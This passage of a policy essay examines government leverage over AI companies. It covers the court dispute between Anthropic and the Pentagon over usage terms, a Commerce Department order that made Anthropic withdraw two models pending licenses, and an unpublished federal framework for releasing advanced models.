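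Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

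Both sides had a serious argument about company power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters elect the president and can't remove Anthropic's executives, so it is reasonable to want the government to make military decisions. But "all lawful uses" leaves officials free wherever Congress has not yet written a rule, and Amodei was concerned that Congress had not written one for AI surveillance. Legislation could set that rule for every supplier.

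A public stake in Anthropic would have changed little here. A government with 5% of the votes could not have made the board accept the Pentagon's terms. Citizens with non-voting shares would have lost a little money when the contracts ended, whether they supported the company or the government.

### The order to withdraw two models

The second dispute was about release. On June 12, 2026, a few days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day to comply.

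The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the technique minor and said that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis for the order. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license. The department has often done this for sales of chips to China, but had never used the power this broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce official later told Congress the order had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be.

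Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In the meantime OpenAI had agreed, under pressure from the administration, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group that the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI did not think this should become the "long-term default".

In less than three weeks, officials had taken a large part in deciding when two leading companies could release their strongest models and who could use them first. They did this without buying shares or taxing profits. Even when a company objects, the law can clearly change decisions that a dividend cannot.

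It is less clear that the public gained a say. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies have no real choice about following it. Citizens can vote against the president, but without seeing the framework they can't check whether officials applied the same standard to Anthropic and OpenAI.

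Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models and wants officials to use it through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company has an interest in rules that make it harder for officials to withdraw its products. Still, such a law would let other people challenge a decision, including those who think officials have approved a model too soon.
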